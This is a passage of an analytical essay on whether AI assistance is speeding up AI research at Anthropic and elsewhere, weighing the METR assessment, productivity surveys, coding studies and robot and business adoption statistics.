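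Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the result also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are handled, and is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or because its models were less tuned to the tests than theirs. If Anthropic was catching up, the doubling could be real for Anthropic but still overstate the speedup in AI research as a whole, because matching a rival's result is easier than reaching it first.

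All of these figures describe "well-specified" tasks, meaning tasks that a program or a language model can grade (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR doesn't know whether messier work has sped up as much.

### The 80% judgement

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic still uses more training compute each year, which explains why its models keep improving, but not why they improve twice as fast as before. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours reports that these could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

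If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. Its effect on software must have been larger, because part of overall progress comes from training compute. If software and training compute had contributed equally before, AI would have roughly doubled the pace of software progress.

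Naam's estimate implied that AI had multiplied total research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6. The METR assessment includes newer models, so both could be right for their periods. But if the 80% figure is roughly correct, the feedback loop at Anthropic is now stronger than Naam's range implies.

Outsiders can do little to check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. One published reason is that the acceleration started around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours. That is weak evidence, since METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Another published reason comes from interviews with researchers, one of whom described colleagues finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous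 contributions will soon matter more.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up the people doing the research by much more than twofold.

Her argument has three steps:

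1. Progress in AI capabilities comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. For example, if each source used to supply half of the progress, algorithms must now supply three halves. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain, or 4 to 9 times.
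3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more help. After several months, Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense means a researcher does ten days' worth of thinking, reading and typing every day, which would help much more than having ten colleagues. Cotra calls the number very uncertain but notes it is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff report.

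The step about experiments is probably the weakest, because it assumes that they did not become more plentiful. If Anthropic had three times as much computing power for experiments as its old trend implied, a threefold speed-up of labour, rather than a ninefold one, would be enough to triple the pace of algorithmic progress. The step also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiments. If experiments are harder to replace than that, even a tenfold speed-up of labour would not triple the pace, and something else must have contributed.

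### One doubling, or a slope that keeps rising

The ECI rises in a straight line when capability grows exponentially, so if the line becomes twice as steep and then stays straight, capability is still growing exponentially, but at a faster rate. With a loop strength above 1, the line would keep getting steeper.

One year of data can hardly distinguish a one-time jump in pace from a pace that keeps rising. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader had Claude redraw METR's chart, and the new trend line rises by about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. The table compares a pace that jumped to 29 points in October 2025 and stayed there with one that started at 15 points then and has risen by a constant percentage since. Both gain 29 points in the first year.

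| Date | Points gained at a steady faster pace | Points gained at a rising pace |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 15 | 10 |
| October 2026 | 29 | 29 |
| April 2027 | 44 | 63 |
| October 2027 | 58 | 123 |

In April 2026 the two curves are only about four points apart. Mythos Preview arrived around then, and one unusually large model could easily create or hide a gap that small. A year after METR's assessment, the gap would be 65 points, large enough to see clearly.

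If the acceleration continued, according to 80,000 Hours, two years' worth of progress would take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the halving went on indefinitely, these periods would add up to two years, and progress would become infinite in October 2027. By Ord's theorem, that would require the time for each trip around the loop to shrink toward zero. So far, the time has halved once. METR thinks the speed-up itself may be increasing, but the public evidence doesn't show a second halving.

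A lasting speed-up can also come from a loop that is too weak to sustain itself. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, steady growth in outside inputs eventually makes software progress settle at a rate proportional to:

1 ÷ (1 − loop strength)

If the self-feedback is 0.4 and AI contributes nothing at first, the formula gives 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. If AI assistance then adds a core loop of 0.4, the total is 0.8 and the formula gives 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. Software progress would end up three times as fast, even though the loop strength is still below 1. It would stay that fast as long as the company kept adding chips and staff at the same rate.

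How long the speed-up lasted is better evidence about feedback than whether it was 1.6-fold or 1.9-fold. Suppose AI tripled the pace of software progress overnight in October 2025, and later models helped no more than that. Faster progress would use up the easier ideas sooner, and the pace would then fall. With a self-feedback of 0.4 and algorithmic efficiency that had been tripling every year, progress would be only about 1.5 times its old pace by October 2026. If the faster pace lasted all year without help from other sources, newer models must have been helping more than older ones, as feedback predicts. The most serious criticism concerns whether the faster pace did last.

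### The jump at Mythos

Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he reads the scores as showing progress only about 1.4 times as fast, according to 80,000 Hours. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main part of its reasoning that Anthropic did not redact.

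METR excludes training compute, but this doesn't fully address Ord's point. Training compute can grow at a steady long-run rate and still rise in large steps, because a company trains a new size of model only occasionally. A step in the middle of a one-year window makes progress that year look fast. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the same possibility when Mythos Preview appeared. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new, larger class, and the jump might be temporary if computing power later returned to its trend.

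But a jump alone does not fit the scores either, because they kept rising steeply with the unreleased models that followed Mythos. dprkay got a good fit by combining a jump with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This is one reader's fit to a handful of points, but it is a reasonable compromise. Karthik Tadepalli also checked the result against public data and was convinced by it, though he had expected to cast doubt on it.

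| Estimate of Anthropic's speed-up | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR, AECI scores with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic, in the Haiku 5.5 documentation | 1.7 |
| dprkay, after allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| Ord, after allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.4 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

The public evidence supports a speed-up of about 1.4 to 1.9 times. METR says it took the doubling more seriously because of the redacted evidence, but outsiders cannot judge how much weight that evidence deserves. According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has also seen the evidence, had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

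### Computing power for running AI

Other sceptics object to the redactions, or think that spending on computing power explains the result, because Anthropic's spending on it seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, these sceptics include David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who both gave their personal views. The newsletter's author, who also writes in a personal capacity, works at OpenAI, so all three work for competitors of Anthropic.

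Hyperdimensional adds that METR ruled out only training compute as a cause. Anthropic also uses compute to run the AI systems that write its code, design its experiments and generate training data, and every leading laboratory has increased this use enormously. The newsletter calls this "weak recursion", in which a technology helps make more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped make iron. In "strong recursion", a technology would plan and build its own successor without people. Hyperdimensional finds ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic but almost none of strong recursion.

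This objection doesn't refute the claim that AI caused the speed-up, because an AI researcher needs chips to run on. METR could also account for Anthropic's spending on agents over time, which was included in its data. But the objection does show why the assessment can't settle whether the loop sustains itself: a self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, and Anthropic's stock was not fixed. If Anthropic's research sped up because it bought far more computing power to run Claude, the speed-up depends on an input that investors still largely pay for.

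Hyperdimensional's distinction between weak and strong recursion is less useful for predicting growth, because whether a feedback loop includes people doesn't determine whether it accelerates or fades.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop further progress within 12 months, including shortages of training compute, compute for experiments, data or ideas for better algorithms. It found no evidence of a serious bottleneck, but its understanding of them changed several times during the 11 weeks, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

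### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to take extra precautions if AI "dramatically" accelerates its research. By Cotra's summary, two conditions must both be met. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

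Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

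In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also become less sure of its own assessment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to reach their limits.

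In September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. A few days before METR published, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a later version of the filing, Anthropic stated that it had crossed the threshold, according to 80,000 Hours. The company based this claim partly on the current pace and partly on what it expects from its next models, so the claim is not purely a measurement. The threshold is also a single cut-off, and speed-ups of 1.97 and 2.03 would have nearly the same effect on the feedback loop.

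### Code, agents and research that Claude leads

Most of what laboratories publish about automation concerns how much work AI does. The best-known examples come from Anthropic, which reports that Claude writes more than 80% of its merged code and that code per engineer has risen eightfold. According to the company, code per engineer was flat for four years, began to rise in 2025 when Claude started running code itself, and rose faster in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer. Tom's Hardware points out that these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and they came out days after Anthropic filed to sell shares.

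Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how an eightfold increase in code affects research. Kwa (2026) applies several standard economic models and concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. This reasoning assumes that the new code is as good as the old, line for line, and no more verbose. Anthropic's warning about the eightfold figure makes this assumption doubtful, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Kwa also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

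A newer measure is the share of research that Claude "leads". Anthropic put it at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people still supervising. The company used its own models to rate the work, so if they misjudged what counts as leading, the whole trend would be affected. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolates the trend to nearly full automation of research by the end of 2027. But the share can rise quickly while AI takes over the easier projects, and the six months of data don't show whether it can lead the hardest ones. The share also doesn't measure whether the projects Claude led produced better models.

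OpenAI publishes less about the pace of its progress but more about individual tasks. The share of its research computing that went to internal coding rose 100-fold. This shows how quickly a laboratory can increase its use of agents, but not how much it uses them. If the share started at 0.1%, it would now be 10%, and if it started at 0.01%, it would be only 1%. Even a precise share would measure only how much computing OpenAI devotes to agents, without showing how much it benefits from them.

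Records of research tasks are a closer measure of real output. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's time horizons or the AI 2027 forecast would have predicted. He reports a similar gap at Google. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to grade them.

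This is compatible with METR's assessment, because Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. But together they suggest that scores may be rising faster than AI's ability to do messy research on its own.

### A trial that found a slowdown

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure how AI tools affected the productivity of 16 experienced open-source developers. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The tools made the developers about 20% slower, according to Feedbagel's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data*. The developers believed the tools had made them roughly 20% faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

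The slowdown result is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. It also came from only 16 people working on code they knew very well, who are not typical of programmers in general. The gap between the developers' impressions of their speed and their measured times is more relevant, because laboratories still base many of their uplift figures on staff impressions.

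METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. METR concluded that its data were too unreliable to measure the current effect. Such trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

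### Why self-reports run high

Surveys avoid that problem because respondents don't have to give anything up. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful their work had become). The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

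Speed and value rise by different amounts because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. Suppose an engineer finishes in one week what would have taken three weeks by hand. Half of it is work she would have done anyway, and the other half is charts and small tools worth a third as much per hour. She works three times as fast, but the value of her week is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 times what it was. Such extra work seems to be common. In a study of its own staff in August 2025, Anthropic found that 27% of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have happened, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*.

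Even the value figures are probably too high. METR looked closely at seven respondents who each gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could view public work by two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, but they may have corrected or overcorrected for the bias. The sample is also unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer.

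The trend may be more reliable than the level if people exaggerate by a similar factor each time. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. By these estimates, the multiple grew by about 54% in the first year and would grow by 25% in the second. The respondents do not expect the effect of AI on their own work to accelerate, but most of them were not at a leading laboratory, and many forecasts of AI progress have been too low.

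Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

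METR had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in May, when its review of the company's February risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing (METR, 2026). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the earlier fourfold figure, taken literally, would mean the company gains as much from Claude as it would if every technical employee worked four times as many hours, including time spent in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

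Even taken at face value, the polls don't settle whether the loop compounds. The calibration put the threshold at about a 15% gain in research effort per ECI point. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would gain about seven points in three months. If productivity doubled over those seven points, it rose about 10% per point, which is below the threshold. If the two polls were only two months apart, the gain would be 15% per point, which is at the threshold.

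### Output and activity

For the feedback loop, output means better algorithms and models, and activity means the code, experiments and agent runs that go into producing them. The table sorts the measures by what they count.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI scores | 1.9 times as fast | Output, on tasks that a program or model can grade |
| METR's 2025 trial | about 20% slower with AI | Output per hour on given tasks, with old tools |
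| METR's survey, value | 1.4 to 2 times | Impressions of output |
| Self-reported speed or productivity | 3 times (METR's survey), 12 times (Anthropic polls) | Mostly impressions of activity |
| Research that Claude leads | 26% | Activity |
| Merged code per Anthropic engineer | 8 times | Activity |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to coding | 100 times | Spending on activity |

Growth in AECI scores is the only current measure of the whole loop's output, so METR's assessment outweighs everything else in the table. This measure may exaggerate acceleration because it leaves out messy tasks and because Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. It can also miss real progress. 80,000 Hours points to mathematics, where score growth has not sped up much even though AI has helped solve problems that had been open for decades.

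Measures of activity have risen much more than output. By mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, but its models were improving only about twice as fast. Some of this gap is expected because ideas get harder to find and experiments still take time. The gap also means that a steep rise in code or agent use is a poor sign of compounding. A laboratory spends the same amount on running agents whether or not they find a better way to train models.

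## Adoption of AI and robots across the economy

Outside AI laboratories, most statistics on automation measure the share of firms that use it, and that share usually rises along an S-shaped curve.

### Why adoption follows an S-curve

People often adopt a new technology because they have seen someone else use it, which leads to logistic growth. Suppose some of 1,000 farmers plant a new kind of seed. Each year, every user tells one randomly chosen farmer about it, and that farmer adopts it if he hasn't already. With ten users, nearly all the listeners are non-users, so about ten more farmers adopt. With 500 users, half the listeners are non-users, so about 250 adopt. With 900 users, only about 90 adopt, because few non-users are left.

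An S-curve can also arise if the farmers never talk. Suppose a few farms would gain a lot from the new seed, a few would gain little, and most are in between. If the price of the seed falls steadily, the few farms with the most to gain buy it first, then the large middle group, then those with the least to gain. Therefore, one can't tell from an S-curve alone whether users influenced one another.

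Where existing users lead others to adopt a technology, adoption creates feedback, but this only adds users and does not improve the technology itself.

### Hybrid corn

The classic study of adoption is by the economist Zvi Griliches. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, examined how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing selected lines of corn. As Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, explains, the data came from the Department of Agriculture and gave the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each state and to smaller districts within the states. Three numbers describe each curve:

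- the origin, or when hybrids took hold in the area
- the slope, or how fast use then approached its final level
- the ceiling, or the percentage at which it levelled off

A state with a slope of 1 a year needs 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and a state with a slope of 0.5 needs 8.8 years. If the first state has a ceiling of 100% and the second 80%, and both start at a tenth of their ceilings, hybrids cover 86% of the corn land in the first state after four years but only 36% in the second. (These two states are invented.)

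Griliches attributed much of the variation in hybrid corn adoption to profit. Seed companies first entered areas where they expected good sales at low cost, so adoption began earlier there. The speed of adoption and its ceiling, the share it finally reached, depended partly on how much farmers gained by switching. A ceiling below 100% was thus an economic limit, which a better hybrid could raise. Ceilings on AI use may also rise as AI gets cheaper and more capable.

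The curves accounted for at least 98% of the variation in the data (R-squared values of 0.98 and above), according to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*. Griliches (1960) found the same pattern for combines, corn pickers and other farm machines.

It is much easier to fit a curve to a finished process than to forecast an unfinished one. An exponential curve fit the use of US airlines well from 1930 to 1944, but a researcher who added later figures judged that a logistic curve fit better.

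### Two questions in one US survey

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that each two-weekly round goes to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses. Until autumn 2025, the survey asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025, the Bureau broadened the question to use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Reported AI use was 7% to 13% in September under the old question, depending on firm size, and 17.3% across all firms in November under the new one. Most of the apparent jump between the two series comes from the change in wording.

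On the old question, Fortune (2024) reported a rate of 3.7% for the autumn of 2023 and 5.4% for February 2024. The rate was about 9% by the end of June 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) calculates that the rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. If it ended that year between 9% and 10%, it gained about four percentage points, roughly twice the previous year's gain. That favours exponential growth, or the early part of a logistic curve, over linear growth.

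In the same month, the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use falling among large companies. Willison updated the chart in November 2026 and found that use had since risen in every size group, reaching 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees.

On the new question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. A straight line between those two readings passes through 21.1% in late April, an exponential through 20.8%, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% through 20.9%. The actual figure in spring was 19.8%, according to Your AI Reference (2026). That is below all three curves by more than they differ from one another, so the new series can't be used to choose among them.

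Firms slightly underestimated the rise in AI use. In surveys from December to May, 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The national rate also mainly reflects small firms, because most firms are small. AI use among businesses with fewer than 20 workers hardly changed between December and May. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but weighting firms by employment raised the figure to 32%.

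### From 18% to 78%

Adoption is far higher in other surveys. Allen cites a population survey in which about 41% of respondents used generative AI for work in November 2025. BABL AI's *New International Survey Finds 70% of Firms Using AI* reports a survey of business executives in which 78% of US firms used AI. If adoption followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the fastest growth would still be ahead at 18% adoption and already over at 78%. The same economy can therefore appear to be on either side of that point, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use.

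Two surveys of small businesses come closest to showing a change in the rate of AI adoption. The US Chamber of Commerce found that 66% of small businesses use AI, up eight percentage points in a year, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). A Goldman Sachs survey of owners who have been through its training programme found that 86% now use AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

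| Survey | Share using AI | Shape the data favour |
|---|---|---|
| US Census, old question | 3.7% (autumn 2023), 5.4% (February 2024), about 9% (June 2025) | Exponential or early logistic |
| US Census, new question | 17.3% (November 2025), 19.8% (spring 2026), 24.6% (October 2026) | Cannot tell |
| UK firms, survey of executives | 61% (early 2025), 71% (early 2026) | Cannot tell from two readings |
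| US Chamber, small businesses | 23% (2023), 58% (2025), 66% (2026) | Logistic |
| Goldman Sachs programme | 56% (2024), 77% (2025), 86% (2026) | Logistic |

A logistic curve fitted to the three Goldman Sachs readings has a ceiling of about 90%, but that estimate is unreliable because a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit almost any three readings that level off. The slowdown itself is clearer, because the yearly gain fell from 21 percentage points to nine. However, the respondents had taken a business course, so they are not typical business owners.

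Most of this use is also shallow. Only 18% of the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey used AI agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), and 15% of all respondents had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The agent figure suggests that agent use could be at the start of its own S-curve while chatbot use approaches the end of one, though one survey can't show how agent use is growing.

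*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Executives who used AI spent little time on it on average, and the mean across the survey was 1.5 hours a week.

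The executives surveyed in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. That productivity gain is about what the US averaged in a single year between 1948 and 2014. Most of the executives had seen no effect from AI when they answered, between November 2025 and January 2026. Their answers are good evidence that AI had not yet transformed ordinary firms, but weaker evidence about what agents released since then will do.

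### Five million factory robots

Robot statistics count machines rather than users, so they come closer to measuring automation capacity. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The number of robots in operation grew by 9% to five million, more than double the total seven years earlier.

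If the stock had exactly doubled in seven years, exponential growth would have meant a constant rate of 10.4% a year, while linear growth would have meant a yearly rate that fell from 14% to about 8%. The reported rate was 9% in both 2024 and 2025, between the two predictions for recent years, so the stock figures don't show whether growth is slowly exponential or linear.

The stock of robots rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots made up for old ones that dropped out of use.

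Yearly installations are even harder to interpret. Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade* reports that they peaked in 2022 and were still 2% below that record in 2024. They then grew by 11%, although the figures up to 2024 could reasonably have suggested that the market had reached its ceiling. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year after 2026. That is close to the average rate over the decade to 2024, when installations a little more than doubled. Steady growth of 7% a year would be exponential, with installations doubling every ten years, but the actual figures vary too much to confirm this pattern.

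China accounted for nearly all of the latest increase in robot installations. It installed 295,000 robots in 2024, according to The Robot Report, and 354,000 in 2025. Subtracting these from the world totals leaves about 247,000 for the rest of the world in each year. Installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany, and rose by 12% in the United States.

The federation's president, quoted in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), credits China's national robotics strategy. The federation also expects labour shortages to keep demand growing. Both the strategy and the shortages are outside influences on demand rather than feedback from earlier robots.

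Robot adoption still seems far from a worldwide ceiling. Factories worldwide average 152 robots per 10,000 employees, compared with 1,066 in South Korea, the leading country, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). If the rest of the world matched South Korea with the same number of factory workers, the stock of robots would be seven times as large. Reaching that level would take about 23 years if the stock grew 9% a year. South Korea's yearly installations have been roughly flat since 2019, so growth can stall in individual countries long before then.

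### More code, fewer extra releases

Adoption figures don't measure how much more adopters produce. The best evidence of this comes from software, where each stage of the work leaves a record. Programmers write lines of code, group them into commits, and submit batches of commits as pull requests for colleagues to review. Once the changes are ready for users, the team publishes a release.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many who seem not to use AI may use it privately. The table shows the combined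 effect of all three generations.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks further after release. Developers have published more new apps since mid-2025 in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. A growing share of new apps never find even a modest audience. The data don't show whether many of these apps are poor or users need time to discover them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves.

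Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, so extra code can replace very little reviewing. If AI did 80% of the tasks in Tadepalli's formula for AI research, that value would limit output to about 8.5 times its level without AI, while his central value of 0.61 would allow 62 times. The comparison is rough because a laboratory can use a faster training program the same day, without packaging it for customers or waiting for downloads, so it may lose less of the gain than an app developer.

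Autocomplete raised software releases, the last step in the chain, by 10%, and the later agents that work alongside developers raised them by 20%. This is a small sign of compounding in ordinary software work, because compounding requires newer systems to help more than older ones.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

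AI probably accounts for only part of that doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects that were not clearly different from zero, although these methods may mistake gains from growing AI use for changes that would have happened over time anyway. Developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

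Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. The AI cost per pull request rose from under $2 to about $19, which is still very little compared with an engineer's salary.

Human review did not keep up. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, which is reassuring, but this measure misses hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company relieved the review bottleneck by automating reviews, as optimists about AI research expect laboratories to do. It may take years to find out whether the automated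 reviews are good enough.

### Industries that make automation

Automation could compound even if adoption across the economy is slow. Suppose one firm in 200 makes software tools, chips, robots or power equipment. If all of those firms adopted AI and no others did, the Census rate would rise by only half a percentage point, even if the feedback loop had become far stronger. The rate also doesn't measure how heavily each firm uses AI. The company that He and colleagues studied increased its spending on Claude Code twentyfold, yet a survey would have counted it as one adopter both before and after.

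Weak demand does matter for the revenue loop, but revenue depends on how much customers spend, not on how many of them there are.

Fast adoption doesn't prove compounding. Hybrid corn spread across whole states within a few years, but growing it helped breeders develop the next hybrid only by bringing in money from seed sales. Much of today's AI use is similar. Among the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey that use AI, 65% use it to write marketing copy. A restaurant that writes its ads with a chatbot may pay a little toward the next model, but writing those ads does nothing to speed up the research.

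The feedback loop depends on automation in the industries that produce automation, and on how much it reduces the human work they need. AI adoption is high in software. The US information sector, which includes software publishers, had the highest rate of AI use in the spring Census figures, at 39.7%. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Python is the main language of AI research. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI had raised programmers' output by only 3.6% by the end of 2024, before most coding agents were available. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026.

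Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. AI training code is mostly recent, so the 44% figure is probably the better guide to the software loop.

For chip and robot production, the closest evidence is the number of robots in electronics and machinery factories. In China, the electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 robots in 2025, up 16%, and the metal and machinery industry installed 78,700, up 44%, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). Together they accounted for almost half of China's new robots and more than a quarter of the world's. In the United States, each industry installed only about 3,000. If robots start to speed up the production of robots, China is the most likely place for it to happen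 first.

The electronics and machinery categories are too broad to show that automation is already feeding into further automation. Electronics factories make phones and kitchen appliances as well as chips, and machinery factories make far more than robots. A single year's growth also can't show whether the growth rate is rising. A more direct test would be whether it takes fewer hours of human work to make each robot and its parts as factories install more robots.

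None of these figures covers power generation, which could limit the whole loop as the gearboxes do in the hypothetical robot factory.
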